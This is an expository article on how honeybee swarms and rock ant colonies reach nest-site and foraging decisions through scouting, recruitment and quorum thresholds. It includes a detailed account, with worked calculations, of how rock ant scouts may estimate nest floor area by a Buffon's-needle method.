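# How Ant and Bee Colonies Make Near-Optimal Decisions from Simple Individual Rules

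## How a colony can decide without a decision-maker

In collective decision-making, a colony of ants or bees chooses a nest, a route or how to divide its foragers among food sources without any member directing the others. A colony here means a queen, her workers and their brood (eggs, larvae and pupae), taken as one unit. The queen lays the eggs, and the workers, which do not normally reproduce, do almost everything else, including making these decisions.

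The clearest cases come from house-hunting, and most of the evidence comes from two species. In late spring or early summer, a strong colony of honeybees (*Apis mellifera*) divides. The old queen leaves the hive with about half the workers, forming a swarm that can number 10,000 bees. The swarm hangs in a cluster from a branch while some of its members look for a hollow tree. Rock ants (*Temnothorax albipennis*) face a similar task in much smaller colonies. They nest in small cavities, and the whole colony has to move when its nest breaks open. Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011) collected six colonies on the Dorset coast of England for the experiment in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, and each had between 80 and 200 workers.

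A colony choosing a new nest has to settle on one site. If a colony with one queen splits between two sites, one part of it has no queen. Foragers, however, can spread themselves over several flower patches at once. The review *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates* distinguishes consensus decisions, in which the group commits to one of several exclusive options, from combined decisions, in which members influence one another but don't have to choose the same option.

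### Who sees what

The workers choose the nest, not the queen. Seeley and Buhrman (2001), in *Nest-site selection in honey bees*, kept each swarm's queen in a ten-centimetre cage fastened to the stand on which the swarm hung, so she could not inspect any sites. The workers still searched, danced and took off towards a nest box. None of these swarms reached its box, because the queen stayed behind in her cage, so she matters to the move even though she takes no part in the search. Among rock ants, workers carry the queen to the new nest along with the brood. The queen has even less to do with choosing routes and food sources, which foragers find while she stays at home.

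Knowledge of the possible nest sites is divided among many bees, and most workers have little of it. In a swarm of 10,000, a few hundred bees take part in the search, according to Seeley, Visscher and Passino's 2006 *American Scientist* article, *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*. The rest hang still, which probably saves the swarm's energy. Most bees that visit sites visit only one, according to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*. Together, though, the searchers typically examine a dozen or more cavities and judge each on at least six properties, according to Seeley and Buhrman.

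Colonies decide collectively partly because a single ant usually can't get to all the options in time. *Collective versus individual cognition in decision-making by ant colonies* reports that a single *Temnothorax* worker who does can make the choice that normally falls to the colony. Fully informed single ants were also more prone than colonies to certain systematic errors, so pooling what individual ants know may do more than make up for what each has missed.

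### Scouts, recruitment and quorums

A scout is a worker that searches for and inspects nest sites or food sources. When a rock ant nest breaks, for example, scouts look for another cavity. Recruitment is any behaviour by which one insect brings others to a site. A rock ant recruits by tandem run, leading a single nestmate to the site. A honeybee recruits by waggle dance, a repeated movement that signals the site's direction and distance. The number of repetitions signals how highly the dancer rates the site.

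Recruitment can create positive feedback, in which support for an option brings it more support. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* describes how an ant that has followed a tandem run inspects the site herself and may then go back and lead a run of her own.

When the number of insects at a site passes a threshold, called a quorum, individuals change their behaviour and commit the colony to that site. Rock ants that meet enough nestmates in a new cavity stop leading tandem runs and start carrying the rest of the colony there, which is much faster. In honeybees, Seeley, Visscher and Passino noticed that swarms began to prepare for flight once 15 or more bees were at a nest box together. Scouts spend most of their time back at the swarm, so 15 at the box at once meant roughly 150 visitors in all.

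Given the same evidence, faster decisions are more often wrong, a relation called the speed–accuracy trade-off. *Speed versus accuracy in collective decision making* (Franks, Dornhaus and colleagues, 2003) found that rock ant colonies chose nests more quickly in harsh conditions than in mild ones, but discriminated less well between them. The ants had discovered all the available nests before they began to move, so the errors came from misjudging nests rather than from missing them.

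In an invented example, scouts find a poor site at hour 0 and a good one at hour 5, and each site starts with two supporters. Scouts recruit harder for better sites, so the number of supporters grows by half every hour at the good site and by only a quarter at the poor one. With a quorum of 15, the poor site wins because it reaches 15 supporters just after hour 9, while the good site takes until almost hour 10. With a quorum of 30, the good site wins at about hour 11.7, before the poor site would reach 30 at about hour 12.1. The colony can therefore choose the better site without any insect comparing the two, because support grows faster there. A higher quorum gives the faster growth more time to make up for a late start, but in this example it delays the decision by more than two and a half hours.

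Real swarms can overcome such head starts. In one of Seeley and Buhrman's trials, the scouts found the best box nearly four hours after a mediocre one, and the swarm still chose the best.

### How the subject grew

The research goes back to the zoologist Karl von Frisch, who worked out how a honeybee's waggle dance encodes the location of a food source. In the 1950s Martin Lindauer, then working with von Frisch in Munich, noticed that bees dancing on the surface of a swarm carried neither nectar nor pollen, and suspected that they were reporting nest sites. He watched several swarms for days, marking each new dancer with a dot of paint. At first the dances pointed to many places, but over several hours they narrowed to one, and the swarm flew there. He sometimes managed to follow it on foot. Seeley and Buhrman (1999), in *Group decision making in swarms of honey bees*, repeated his observations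 with video and individually labelled bees, and controlled experiments with nest boxes followed. At about the same time, Mallon, Pratt and Franks, in *Individual and collective decision-making during nest site selection*, used rock ants to ask whether a small society with slow recruitment could also spread a decision over many individuals. Modellers have since applied mathematics from the study of brains to both insects. The older ant papers call the species *Leptothorax albipennis*, which is now *Temnothorax albipennis*; *Noise, cost and speed-accuracy trade-offs* gives both names.

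### Three claims that "near-optimal" can make

"Near-optimal" can mean that a colony usually picks the best option. Seeley and Buhrman tested this by offering swarms five nest boxes, one excellent and four mediocre but acceptable. Four out of five swarms chose the excellent box. Swarms choosing at random would produce exactly that result with a probability of 0.0064, so chance is a poor explanation. Five trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate, though, because swarms that were right only half the time would still choose correctly at least four times in about 19% of five-trial sets. Seeley and Buhrman ranked the boxes by what bees had preferred in earlier tests and explicitly assumed that these preferences serve the colony well, so the experiment shows only that swarms are good at choosing what bees prefer.

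The narrower, more mathematical claim about speed is that a colony decides as fast as possible for its error rate, so no other way of using the same evidence would make as few mistakes in less time on average. The standard is the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical rule for when to stop gathering evidence. In *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies*, Marshall, Dornhaus and colleagues (2009) analysed models of house-hunting colonies and concluded that colonies may be able to meet this standard if the groups of insects gathering evidence for rival sites compete directly. This result is about models, whose predictions experimenters can check. A swarm's record of picking good boxes does not show that it decides as fast as possible.

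The benefit claim is that the colony gains nearly the greatest possible benefit, counting both the value of its choice and what it loses by taking time to choose. This claim is the closest to what matters for survival. Marshall and Reina (2024), in *On aims and methods of collective animal behaviour*, argue that researchers took their concern with accuracy from psychology, where laboratory tasks often reward subjects for being right. A wild colony is affected by the value of the nest it chose, whether or not a slightly better one was nearby.

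A decision can satisfy the best-option claim and fail the benefit claim badly. Suppose a swarm has found two sites, one worth 100 units of future benefit to the colony and the other 98, and loses 2 units for every hour it spends in the open. Settling on either site takes at least two hours, so the most it can gain is 100 − 4 = 96. If the swarm takes 20 hours and picks the better site, its net benefit is 100 − 40 = 60. If it takes the worse site after two hours, its net benefit is 98 − 4 = 94. The quick choice is an error by the standard of accuracy, but it captures 98% of the available benefit, compared with less than two thirds for the slow, correct choice. The slow swarm may even satisfy the speed claim, if no procedure could have told two such similar sites apart sooner at the same error rate.

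Deciding too quickly can be just as harmful. Suppose the two sites are worth 30 and 28, a third worth 100 turns up at hour 10, and each hour spent deciding subtracts 2 from the result. A swarm that chooses the better of the first two sites after two hours nets 26, while one that waits and chooses the third site by hour 12 nets 76.

When two sites are exactly equal in quality, accuracy can't distinguish a good decision from a bad one. Bose, Reina and Marshall (2017), in *Collective decision-making*, use this case to argue that decisions should be judged by value. If both sites are poor, the swarm does best to wait for another, and if both are good, it should take either one quickly, because waiting uses up food and prolongs the time without shelter. Criteria other than value and time may also matter. Marshall and Reina point to work on emigrating colonies in which cohesion, getting everyone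 into the same nest, diverged from accuracy as the number of options grew. A claim that the colony benefits therefore means little unless it specifies which benefits count and how heavily to weigh delay.

### Optimal behaviour without a calculation of the optimum

A colony could satisfy the benefit claim without anything inside it having worked out the best choice. A system is as-if optimal when it behaves as an optimizer of some stated quantity would, whatever goes on inside. It computes the optimum internally only if some part of it, or the whole system together, represents what the alternatives would yield and selects the one with the highest yield.

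In a model by Robinson and colleagues, a colony can sort good nests from poor ones even though no ant compares them. Each simulated ant has a fixed threshold of acceptability. When she finds a nest, she assesses its quality with some error and commits to it if her estimate exceeds her threshold. Otherwise she keeps searching, with no memory of the nests she has already visited. With the settings they used, an ant accepted the good nest on 76% of visits and the poor one on 24%. If searching ants find the two equally often, about three in four will end up committed to the good nest, and recruitment can then enlarge that majority. Robinson and colleagues chose the quality values and thresholds arbitrarily, so these percentages are not measurements of real ants.

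Real ants may not be quite so simple. Robinson and colleagues also fitted workers with radio tags and offered colonies three new nests. Their data suggested that individual ants do not compare the nests and choose the best, but did not rule out that an ant's experience of one nest shifts her standard for the next. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, a study of the related ant *Temnothorax rugatulus*, concludes that single workers have some ability to compare nests directly. The threshold rule is enough to explain the colony's performance in the cases the model covered, but this does not show that ants use only that rule.

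Marshall and colleagues draw a parallel between insect colonies and primate brains. In both, separate populations build up evidence for each alternative until one reaches a threshold. One could therefore object that the colony does compute, with insects in place of nerve cells. The parallel is a good one, and the as-if reading can accept it. Information about the sites does pass through the colony, and the traffic at the sites does pick out the better one. But the colony doesn't have to work out whether the chance of a better site justifies staying in the open another hour. Even a colony that hurries in harsh conditions need not calculate this, because each ant can just respond to the conditions in a set way. On this view, natural selection did the optimizing by shaping how the insects respond.

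An experiment could detect this distinction, because a system that computes the optimum can do so again for a new problem. Marshall and Reina think that animals facing a simple task are more likely to use mechanisms that work as if solving the problem they evolved for. They expect this even more of a colony, which has no central control to switch it to a different rule. If they are right, a colony in an artificial arena, given a task its ancestors never faced, should keep applying its old rule even when the rule works badly.

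## How a single rock ant measures the floor of a nest

Before a rock ant colony chooses between nests, individual scouts assess each one, including its size. A scout is two or three millimetres long, and the floor is usually hundreds of times larger than she is, so she can't see across it in the dark. The crevice also has an irregular outline, so she couldn't judge its area well from its length and width. The leading explanation of how she measures the floor comes from Buffon's needle, an eighteenth-century problem in probability.

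### From a dropped needle to a floor area

The Comte de Buffon asked how likely a needle is to land across a join when it is dropped at random on a floor of parallel boards. Suppose the needle's length B is less than the distance d between neighboring joins. A needle lying at an angle θ to the joins spans B sin θ across the boards, so it crosses a join with probability B sin θ/d. If every angle is equally likely, sin θ averages 2/π, and the probability of a crossing is 2B/(πd).

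The same reasoning gives the area of a floor from two tangles of line scattered over it. Cut both tangles into pieces so short that each is almost straight. Take a piece of length s from one and a piece of length l from the other, and drop them at random on a floor of area A. If the angle between them is θ, they cross only when the midpoint of one falls inside a parallelogram centred on the other, with sides s and l and area sl sin θ. The probability of this is sl sin θ/A, which averages 2sl/(πA) over all angles. Adding this up over every pair of pieces gives the expected number of crossings between tangles of total lengths S and L:

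N = 2SL/(πA), and therefore A = 2SL/(πN).

Average numbers of crossings add up even when the crossings are not independent, so joining the pieces into two long, winding paths doesn't change the result. The shape of the floor doesn't matter either. For paths of fixed length, halving the floor's area doubles the average number of crossings. The formula requires at least one of the paths to cover the floor evenly, and the two paths to meet at all angles equally often.

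Ecologists used this formula long before anyone applied it to a scout ant. They used it to calculate the length of plant roots, for example, and in 1982 Nigel Franks used it to estimate the number of army ant colonies on an island in Panama.

### Two visits to one cavity

Mallon and Franks (2000), in *Ants estimate area using Buffon's needle*, proposed that a scout supplies both paths herself. On her first visit she wanders through the cavity, typically for a few minutes, laying a trail of pheromone, a chemical that an animal releases as a signal to others or to itself. She then leaves, often for the old nest, and returns after a median of 145 seconds. On her second visit she takes a new route and repeatedly crosses her first trail. Frequent crossings indicate a small floor. She has to recognise her own trail because several scouts may explore a cavity at once. If they all left the same scent,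 the number of crossings would also depend on how many scouts had been there.

To watch this, Mallon and Franks made nests from cardboard sandwiched between microscope slides, filmed individually painted scouts and traced their paths by computer. Eleven scouts walked a median of 726 mm on the first visit and 498 mm on the second. The median number of crossings between the two paths was 178 in the centre of the nest and 172 near the walls, or about 350 in all. The formula then gives

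A = (2 × 498 × 726)/(π × 350) ≈ 660 mm².

Mallon and Franks show their standard nest in a scale drawing but do not state its floor area. In *Universality in ant behaviour*, a later study of the same species, the smaller of two laboratory nests measured 35 by 28 mm, or 980 mm². If the standard nest was about that size, the estimate is a third too low.

Wall-following could account for some of the gap. Scouts spend much of their time near the walls, so both paths are dense there and cross more often than evenly spread paths would. But paths that run side by side along a wall cross less often than paths at random angles, which raises the estimate. Using medians adds another error, because the median path lengths and median crossing counts may not come from the same ant. The calculation is therefore only a rough check that scouts walk far enough and cross their trails often enough for the method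 to work.

### Does she recognise her own trail?

Scouts usually spend less time in a cavity on each return visit. Mallon and Franks used this to test whether a scout could tell that she had been there before. When they swapped the nest for a clean one after each visit, the scout spent as long in it as she had the first time. When they moved the original nest and put it back, her visits still became shorter, so the disturbance had not caused the longer visits. They then replaced the nest with one explored by a nestmate (16 ants) or by an ant from another colony (14 ants). In both cases the scout stayed about as long as on a first visit, so apparently she responded only to her own marks.

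Scouts also reacted when they reached the old trail. Mallon and Franks analysed the second visits of nine ants, and six slowed down significantly at crossings. The median speed fell from 5.80 to 3.79 mm per second in the centre of the nest, and from 4.53 to 3.04 near the walls. The other three ants showed no significant change in speed, although a scout could presumably notice a crossing without slowing down.

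These experiments did not identify the chemical. *The Bayesian superorganism* raises the possibility that some ant markings are footprints of hydrocarbons, waxy compounds from the body surface, rather than signals that take extra energy to produce. The area rule would work with footprints too, provided they last a few minutes and differ enough between ants.

### Which nests the colonies chose

Colonies respond to nest size. Mallon and Franks broke open the nests of 16 colonies and offered each a choice of three new ones. Eight colonies chose the standard nest, seven chose the nest twice that size, and one chose the nest half that size. In another test, all 15 colonies preferred a standard nest to one with five-eighths of its floor area.

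For the three-nest test, Mallon and Franks pooled the two larger sizes and reported a probability below 0.001. That assumes a colony choosing at random would pick the half-size nest half the time, but with three nests it would do so only a third of the time. The probability that at most one of 16 colonies would pick it by chance is then about 0.014. This is still good evidence of a preference, though the 15-to-0 result is stronger.

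A scout could in principle judge a nest's size by the length of its walls. To test this, Mallon and Franks built a half-size nest with the same internal perimeter as the standard one, and colonies chose the standard nest by 10 to 3. This is evidence against the use of perimeter, but it is not overwhelming. Their one-tailed test, which considered only a preference for the larger nest, was just significant (p = 0.046), and a two-tailed test gives p = 0.09.

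Another possible measure is the average distance a scout can walk before she hits a wall. A partial barrier down the middle of a standard nest shortens that distance while barely changing the floor area. Six colonies chose the open nest and nine chose the divided one, which is evidence against this measure even though the sample is small. If the barrier had made colonies reject the nest as often as they rejected the half-size nest in the perimeter test, the chance of nine or more choosing it would have been only about 0.2%.

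### The removed floor sheet

A direct test has to change the number of crossings without changing the nest. Mallon and Franks did this by removing part of a scout's private trail, since they could not add to it. They laid two sheets of clear plastic on the floor of a half-size nest and cut holes in the upper one over half the floor area. Exploring scouts left part of their trail on the upper sheet and part on the lower sheet where the holes exposed it. Fifteen minutes after the start, Mallon and Franks pulled out the upper sheet and about half the trail with it. The alternative was a standard nest, from which they removed the lower sheet to match the disturbance.

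Halving both L and A in the formula leaves N unchanged, so a scout that relied on crossings should mistake the half-size nest for a standard one, and colonies should split about evenly between the two. Twelve colonies chose the standard nest and eight chose the half-size one. Mallon and Franks took this as strong support for the rule.

The support is weaker than that because 20 choices are too few to rule out a sizeable preference, even though the 12-to-8 split does not differ significantly from an even one (p = 0.50). If colonies had a 70% chance of choosing the standard nest, a one-tailed test at the 5% level would miss that preference in 58% of experiments this size.

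The results support the rule only if removing the sheet made colonies more willing to accept a small nest. Three of 13 colonies (23%) chose a half-size nest in the perimeter test, which used no sheet, and eight of 20 (40%) did when the sheet had been removed. The difference is in the predicted direction but well within what chance would produce (two-tailed Fisher's exact test, p = 0.46). The contrast with the three-nest test, where one colony in 16 chose the half-size nest, is larger (p ≈ 0.03), but those colonies had two acceptable nests to choose from instead of one. None of the five choice experiments included the most useful comparison, a half-size nest with both sheets left in place.

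The timing may also have weakened the effect. The experimenters removed the sheet after 15 minutes, not between each scout's two visits. A typical visit lasted under two minutes, so some scouts could have finished both visits before then. Others may have first arrived afterwards and laid a complete trail on the lower sheet. Neither group would have been fooled, so the experiment might have produced only a modest shift even if the rule is right.

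Şahin and Franks simulated the experiment with a virtual robot in *Measurement of Space* (2002) and found that removing half the trail made the small nest seem larger than the standard one, not equal to it. They suggested that real colonies might have rejected the small nest because it seemed too large, or because the sheet had also removed scent along the walls, which scouts might use when checking for gaps. The first explanation fits poorly with the three-nest test, in which seven colonies moved into a nest twice the standard size. Testing the second would require an experiment that removed scent only from the centre.

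Even a clear result would not have ruled out the possibility that a scout responds to the overall strength of her own scent rather than to separate crossings. The same length of trail is packed more densely in a smaller nest, so a scout using scent strength would make the same choices as one using crossings, and removing half the trail would mislead both. Slowing at crossings shows that a scout detects the trail, but not that she uses the crossings to judge the nest.

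### How accurate the crossings are

The rule works only if crossings are reliably more frequent in nests that are too small than in nests that are large enough. Mugford, Mallon and Franks (2001), in *The accuracy of Buffon's needle*, tested this by following marked scouts through large and small nests. *Embodied Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 2021) reports that they found crossings 1.96 times as frequent in a nest half the required size, close to the factor of two that the formula predicts for paths of the same length. Visits also lasted about as long in nests of different sizes, according to the summary in *Area measurement of large closed regions with a mobile robot* (Şahin, Girgin and Uğur, 2006). This matters because an ant that stayed longer on its first visit would lay more trail, which would make the same nest seem smaller.

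This is the best quantitative support for the rule, although it shows only that the information is available to scouts, not that they use it. It also makes the low estimate of 660 mm² less worrying. Wall-following may distort the absolute figure, but if it distorts the estimates for both nests by about the same factor, the ratio between those estimates will still be roughly correct.

A scout can't avoid the walls, because she also has to check them for gaps that would make the nest hard to defend. Şahin and Franks varied how strongly their simulated scout was attracted to walls. With a weak attraction, she reliably told a standard nest from a half-size one. As the attraction grew, she inspected more of the perimeter but measured area less accurately, until the half-size nest produced fewer crossings than the standard one. In the small nest she made more circuits of the walls in the same time,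 and her trails merged into a few thick bands that she could no longer cross separately.

Hunt, O'Shea-Wheller and colleagues (2014) recorded 89 scouts entering an unfamiliar cavity and found that they turned left significantly more often than right (*Ants show a leftward turning bias when exploring unknown nest sites*). In a branching cavity, scouts tended to follow the walls, and at the second junction 50 went left and 30 went right. If a scout enters by the same door and turns the same way on both visits, her second path is not a fresh random sample. This could spoil her estimate if the two paths stay close for too long, but the 1.96-fold ratio suggests that in simple rectangular nests they separate soon enough.

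Şahin and colleagues found that the method worked well in arenas of different shapes when a robot wandered at random and did not seek out walls. In simulation, crossings per unit of path were nearly the same in round and square arenas of equal area, and partial barriers had little effect. A physical robot drew its two paths with felt pens of different colours in arenas of one, two and four square metres, with five trials in each. The number of crossings clearly distinguished the three sizes. However, the method overestimated the size of very small arenas, where trails merged. Şahin and colleagues also did not expect it to work in a space divided into many rooms, which some natural crevices may resemble more closely than a cardboard rectangle does.

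Franks co-wrote both studies that tracked scouts' crossings and the 2002 simulation, so the evidence is less independent than the number of papers suggests. A group that did not include him ran the robot experiments, but those tested the method rather than the ants.

### Preferences in related species

Some related ants choose nests by more than floor area. In *The cavity-dwelling ant Leptothorax curvispinosus uses nest geometry*, Pratt and Pierce (2001) studied a species, now called *Temnothorax curvispinosus*, that nests in hollow acorns. In laboratory choices, colonies rejected cavities close to the median volume of natural nests in favour of larger ones. They also preferred compact cavities with high ceilings, much like the inside of an acorn, to thin crevices. A scout who applied Buffon's rule to every surface she walked on would learn the cavity's surface area, but not its height or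 volume, so ants with these preferences must use some other cue, perhaps alongside path crossings.

Ants also seem to prefer larger nests outdoors. For *The cavity-nest ant Temnothorax crassispinus prefers larger nests*, Mitrus (2014) set out 160 hollow wooden nests at the edge of a forest in Poland, in equal numbers of four sizes from about 415 to 980 cubic millimetres. A year later he recovered 120, of which 54 held colonies, and the larger nests were occupied more often (p = 0.015). He noted that competition could explain part of the pattern if large colonies drove smaller ones out of the best nests. The experiment did not test how ants measure a cavity, but his laboratory work showed that a colony that misjudged one might not fit inside. Two colonies, with 151 and 191 workers, could not fit into nests of 470 cubic millimetres.

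### One visit or two

If a scout needs only crossings to measure a nest, she could in principle lay her trail and monitor crossings in the same visit, saving a journey. *Simulating the Evolution of Ant Behaviour in Evaluating Nest Sites* (Marshall, Kovacs and colleagues, 2003) compared one-visit and two-visit strategies in simulated ants. Each ant wandered around square nests of three sizes and then classified them as small, medium or large. A one-visit ant laid scent and checked for it throughout. A two-visit ant spent the first half of her time laying scent, returned to the entrance and spent the second half checking for it. The ants' scouting time and the settings they used to classify nests evolved under simulated selection that penalised errors heavily and time lightly.

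Neither strategy clearly outperformed the other. One-visit populations reached perfect classification in 45 of 200 runs, and two-visit populations in 41 of 200. Among successful populations, the strategies did not differ significantly in how many generations they needed or how long an assessment took. However, most runs of both kinds failed to reach perfect accuracy, and a difference might still appear in irregular nests, since all the nests in the model were square. The model also did not account for the fact that the two-visit ant uses half as much scent but has to travel back and forth. Marshall, Kovacs and colleagues suggested that real ants may be unable to lay scent and detect it at the same time, or that the two-visit habit may be an accident of evolution. Mallon and Franks suggested that the extra trip may also be useful because it lets the scout check the route between the old nest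 and the new one.

Real ants may not always follow the two-visit rule either. Mallon and Franks write in their abstract that scouts always make more than one visit before recruiting, but in their results only 13 of 18 ants did. The other five either judged size in a single visit or started recruiting without measuring it by the two-visit rule.

### A crossing rate and a threshold

A scout does not need to know π, or even the area, to reject a nest that is too small. Dividing the number of crossings by the length of the second path gives a crossing rate:

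N/S = 2L/(πA).

If she lays about the same length of trail every time, the crossing rate depends only on the floor area. With the median first path of 726 mm, a floor of 980 mm² produces about 0.47 crossings per millimetre walked, and a floor half that size about 0.94. A scout who accepts any nest with a rate below 0.7 would correctly accept the larger nest and reject the smaller one. The factors 2, π and L affect where the threshold should be, but she doesn't have to calculate with them. Şahin and colleagues had to calibrate their robot on arenas of known size before it could turn crossings into an area, but a scout only has to decide whether the nest is big enough.

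The ant does not need to count her crossings of the trail, although Gigerenzer describes her as counting them and remembering the total. In the model by Marshall, Kovacs and colleagues, each encounter with the trail raises an internal level of arousal by a fixed amount, and the level falls steadily between encounters. Frequent crossings keep the level high, so a high level at the end of the visit indicates a small nest. Marshall, Kovacs and colleagues did not claim that real ants work this way, but their model shows that an ant could use the rate of crossings to choose a nest without counting them. Using the rate also makes the length of the second visit less critical. In Mallon and Franks's recordings, the number of crossings rose almost in proportion to time, at about 1.23 per second, so a shorter second visit would make the ant's estimate of the rate noisier but would not bias it.

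The duration of the first visit matters more, because L determines how often a scout will meet her trail on a given floor. First visits most often lasted around 200 seconds, which suggests that scouts keep L fairly steady. A scout who cut her first visit to half its usual duration would lay half the trail, meet it half as often and mistake a half-size nest for a standard one.

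## How a rock ant colony chooses a nest

When a scout has measured a cavity and found it acceptable, most of her colony is still in the broken nest and doesn't know about the new one. Other scouts may have found other cavities. The colony must move into a single nest, preferably the best one, before the exposed queen and brood come to harm.

### From the broken nest to the new one

A minority of workers search for a new nest while the rest stay with the queen and brood. An emergency move can occupy up to 40% of the workers, according to *Improving Decision Speed, Accuracy and Group Cohesion through Early Information Gathering* (Stroeymeyt, Giurfa and Franks, 2010). A scout who finds a cavity checks its darkness, entrance width, ceiling height and floor area. If she accepts it, she starts leading tandem runs to it from the old nest.

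Once the new nest reaches its quorum, the scouts carry adult nestmates, brood and the queen there until the old nest is empty. Carrying is about three times as fast as tandem running. Pratt and colleagues estimated in 2002 that a recruiting ant leads roughly one tandem run every 30 minutes but can carry a nestmate or brood item about every 10 minutes, and later modellers reused these rates.

Tandem runs aren't always necessary. Franks, Stuttard and colleagues (2015), in *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality*, placed two new nests only about ten centimetres from the old one. In 44 emigrations, the median number of tandem runs was zero, because enough scouts found the nests by themselves. Carrying began when 4 to 18 ants were in the chosen nest, and larger colonies tended to wait for more.

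A colony may also start moving into two nests at once. When Stroeymeyt and colleagues offered 33 colonies two identical good nests that none of the ants had seen before, every colony split at first. Split colonies can reunite later, but this requires a second move, in which ants carry their nestmates and brood from one new nest to the other.

### A steep response to the number of ants inside

The change from leading to carrying is abrupt, though it doesn't happen at exactly the same number for every ant. A common formula for the probability p that a recruiting ant carries a nestmate instead of leading a tandem run is

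p = a + (1 − a) × nᵏ/(nᵏ + Qᵏ).

Here n is the number of ants already in the nest, Q is the quorum threshold, k sets how steep the response is, and a is the probability that she carries even when the nest is empty. If a is 0, Q is 10 and k is 4, the probability that she carries is 6% with 5 ants inside, 50% with 10 and 94% with 20. If k were 1, those figures would be 33%, 50% and 67%, and ants would often start carrying to a nest that few others had approved.

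The quorum magnifies small differences in recruitment. Suppose two nests start with two ants each. Each ant at the good nest recruits others at a rate of 0.033 per minute, and ants at the poor nest recruit 20% more slowly. The good nest reaches 10 ants after 49 minutes, when the poor one has about 7. If the 10 ants at the good nest then start carrying at 0.099 loads per minute each, they bring in about 12 more nestmates and brood items before the poor nest reaches 10 ants at minute 61. The good nest then leads by about 22 to 10, and each ant carried there leaves one fewer for the ants at the poor nest to recruit.

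With so few ants, the worse nest can still get ahead by chance. Suppose each ant independently goes to the good nest with probability 0.6. The good nest will be the first to collect 4 ants 71% of the time, 10 ants 81% of the time, and 18 ants 89% of the time. A colony that waits for a larger quorum is therefore less likely to commit to a nest because of a few early mistakes.

### Sensing a quorum without counting

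Work by Stephen Pratt indicates that an ant inside a dark cavity judges how many nestmates are there by how often she bumps into them, so she doesn't have to count them. Franks and colleagues report that she seems to need about two minutes to tell whether the nest has reached its quorum. A scout can judge floor area in a similar way, from how often she crosses her own trail.

The nests that Franks and colleagues used measured 55 by 30 mm, or 1,650 mm². Suppose an ant walks at 5 mm per second and notices any nestmate within 2 mm on either side of her path. She sweeps 20 mm² per second, or 2,400 mm² in two minutes. If 7 other ants are scattered at random and standing still, she has about 10 meetings on average, and if there are 14, she has about 20. She can start carrying nestmates when meetings become frequent enough, without knowing how many ants she has met or whether she has met the same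 one twice.

This method is noisy. An ant that averages 10 random meetings would often have 7 or 13, so it will sometimes act as if the nest were fuller or emptier than it is. The same number of ants would also meet half as often on a floor twice as large, so a fixed meeting rate corresponds to more ants in a larger nest.

### Choosing a nest whose quality changes

A quorum builds up over time, so it can average out changes in a nest's quality. Franks and colleagues tested this by giving colonies a choice between a nest that stayed mediocre and one that alternated between good and poor. The ants prefer dark nests, so the researchers made the second nest good by laying a red filter over its roof and poor by removing the filter. The nest was good for 25%, 50% or 75% of each ten-minute cycle.

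Colonies reached a quorum within three hours in 44 of 60 trials. They chose the changing nest in 5 of 15 trials when it was good for a quarter of the time, 7 of 14 when it was good for half the time, and 12 of 15 when it was good for three quarters. Only the difference between the one-quarter and three-quarter results was statistically significant, but the three results fall in the order that averaging would produce.

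In a model of the experiment, scouts keep arriving at a nest, and each one either becomes ready to carry nestmates to it or gives up on it. In a good nest, scouts become ready at a rate of 0.024 per minute and give up at a rate of 0.004. In a poor nest, the rates are 0.016 and 0.012. For a nest that is good a quarter of the time, the rates average 0.018 and 0.010, so a scout who finds it becomes ready to carry with probability 0.018/(0.018 + 0.010), or about 64%. The probability is 71% for the mediocre nest and 79% for a nest that is good three quarters of the time. (Franks and colleagues print the average rate of giving up as 0.006 for the nest that is good a quarter of the time, but that is the value for the nest that is good three quarters of the time.)

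The colony can therefore respond to average quality without any ant calculating an average, because ants build up in the nest while it is good and drift away while it is poor. But Franks and colleagues chose rates that put the mediocre nest halfway between good and poor, so the model had to predict no preference in the 50% case. With these settings, the model colony also failed to reach a quorum within three hours, although most real colonies did. The model shows how averaging could work, but the experiment did not follow individual ants closely enough to rule out that each scout did some averaging.

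### Trading accuracy for speed

A colony can decide faster by using a smaller quorum. In the example where 60% of arrivals go to the good nest, a colony with a quorum of 10 needs about 16 arrivals on average and chooses the good nest 81% of the time. With a quorum of 4, it needs fewer than 6 arrivals on average but chooses the good nest only 71% of the time.

Rock ants seem to trade accuracy for speed by lowering their quorum. In 2003, Franks, Dornhaus and colleagues found that colonies they put in harsh conditions chose nests faster, discriminated between them less well and used lower quorums. Masuda, O'shea-Wheller and colleagues (2015), in *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds*, found the same trade-off in a simulated colony of 100 ants. Raising the quorum made decisions slower and more accurate in all the settings they tried.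 But they caution that the change in quorum may play only a minor part in how real colonies respond to an emergency.

Colonies also adjust how many scouts they send out and how soon those scouts recruit. Pratt and Sumpter argued in 2006, from work on acorn ants, that colonies use the same procedure to escape a ruined nest and to move from an intact nest to a better one. In an emergency, the ants search and accept sites at higher rates, so the colony chooses faster but less carefully. When Masuda and colleagues made simulated ants start recruiting sooner, the colony moved faster but was more likely to split between equally good nests.

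A colony that gathers evidence at a fixed rate has to trade accuracy for speed, but it can raise that rate by sending out more scouts. In simulations, this made the colony both faster and more accurate under some settings.

A colony can also gather information about nest sites before it needs to move. Stroeymeyt and colleagues housed 22 colonies in good nests in the middle of an arena, with smaller dishes connected to it by tunnels. For one week, the colonies could explore a good nest and a mediocre one at opposite ends. The experimenters then destroyed the home nests. In a separate trial, the same colonies made the same kind of choice without having seen either nest. With prior experience, the colonies moved faster and a larger share of their ants and brood ended up in the good nest. After 24 hours, all 22 colonies were in the good nest if they had explored beforehand, compared with 17 if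 they had not.

Stroeymeyt and colleagues report p = 0.049 for that last comparison, using a test for separate groups. A paired test is more suitable because the same colonies took part in both trials, and it gives p = 0.06. The larger share of ants and brood in the good nest is stronger evidence (p = 0.017). The trade-off still applied, but the colonies had spent the time on inspection earlier, when the queen and brood were safe and delay did little harm.

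### Scouts who know more than others

Some scouts rely less on the quorum when they already know the nest. For *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants*, Stroeymeyt, Giurfa and Franks again let colonies explore a nest for a week, then replaced it with a clean copy just before the move. They kept other ants out until the first scout to enter had begun recruiting. In 6 of 16 informed colonies, that scout started carrying nestmates before any other worker had entered the nest. She could not have learned that the nest was suitable from nestmates or scent inside it, so she must have remembered it.

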